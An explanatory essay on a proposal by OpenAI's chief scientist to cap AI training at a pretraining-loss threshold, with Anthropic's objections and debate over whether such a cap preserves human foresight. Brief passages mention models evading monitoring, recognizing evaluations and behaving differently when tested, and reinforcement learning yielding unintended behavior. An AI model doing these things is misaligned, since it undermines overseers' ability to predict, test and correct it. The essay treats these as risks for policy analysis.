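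In a podcast released on December 6, Altman said that limits were needed so that people can "still understand and make good predictions about the future" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He didn't think the limits had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter. In the same interview, he said he couldn't confidently predict what 2029 would be like, but he predicted that in 20 or 30 years people would look back and not believe how bad life is now.

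The proposal makes sense only if foresight declines as AI's lead over people grows. If any superhuman mind made the future unknowable, as Vinge sometimes said, the limit would have to be at the human level.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. This first stage of training is called pretraining. The text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, researchers take a text it hasn't seen and look up the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

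loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives several of OpenAI's losses, which the company measured on internal code that it kept out of training. The other columns are calculated from the formula, and the "typical probability" is e^(−loss).

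| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open math problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants laboratories to promise not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete test. His example, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

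### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks.

The most basic problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that GPT-4 and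 GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks laboratories could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. For example, a laboratory might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

A limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of simulated tasks for this training, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

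Comparing laboratories is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one in four chance. If the first model treats the word as a single token, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens, the same total loss is spread over both, and its average loss per token is about 0.69. The models predict the word equally well, but the second appears much better. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still need a common text to test on, since each laboratory tests on its own private code.

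Even a perfect measure might not slow progress for long. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and prefers limits on computing power. If better methods pile up while a limit holds, lifting it could bring a sudden jump, and people might foresee less than if progress had been steady.

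In 1955, von Neumann objected to banning particular technologies. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too close together for anyone to separate them for long, and that military competition would reward whoever broke a ban. Enforcement would have to be worldwide, and he thought any authority strong enough to manage it would be a sign that nations had already settled their conflicts. A limit on general ability avoids the need to separate useful techniques from harmful ones, but it doesn't remove the reward for breaking the rules. OpenAI's pause in September lasted less than two weeks, and the company said it came "at a real competitive cost."

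### Whether a gap in ability measures lost foresight

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it doesn't directly measure AI's lead over people. Even a good measure of that lead would be an imperfect guide to how much people can foresee.

Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, points out that people can mostly follow the games of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. He thinks this depends on the subject, and that in a less restricted setting than chess, intelligence might grow until nobody could understand it.

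How predictable the future is also depends on what people let AI do. An AI far better than any mathematician might have little effect on next year's election if it only writes proofs for a computer to check. Ten million copies of an AI no smarter than an ordinary stock trader could make share prices much harder to predict if they all traded at once. A rule that only limited how capable an AI can be would ban the mathematician but still allow the traders, even though they could make the future less predictable.

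Some evidence suggests that greater capability itself makes models harder to predict. Pachocki expects that as loss falls further, the main methods of checking a model's behavior will work less well, and models will more often recognize when they are being tested. Developers rely on such tests to predict what a model will do after release, and the tests are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it detects them.

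Kaplan writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast a model's general strength after pretraining. But the loss doesn't indicate which capabilities the model will have. Pachocki says of the capabilities he expects at a loss of about 0.7, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

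Forecasts of the loss itself can also fail. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The estimate is based on only 13 models, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss.

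Scoring people's forecasts would show more directly whether they are losing foresight. Before testing a new model, developers could publish the probability that it will pass each of a hundred tests, including tests of whether it tries to evade monitoring. If their Brier scores got worse from one model to the next, that would be a reason to slow down, regardless of the model's perplexity. Someone else would have to choose the tests, since developers could protect their scores by picking tests whose results are easy to predict. The outside evaluators whom Kaplan wants to work inside laboratories could do this.
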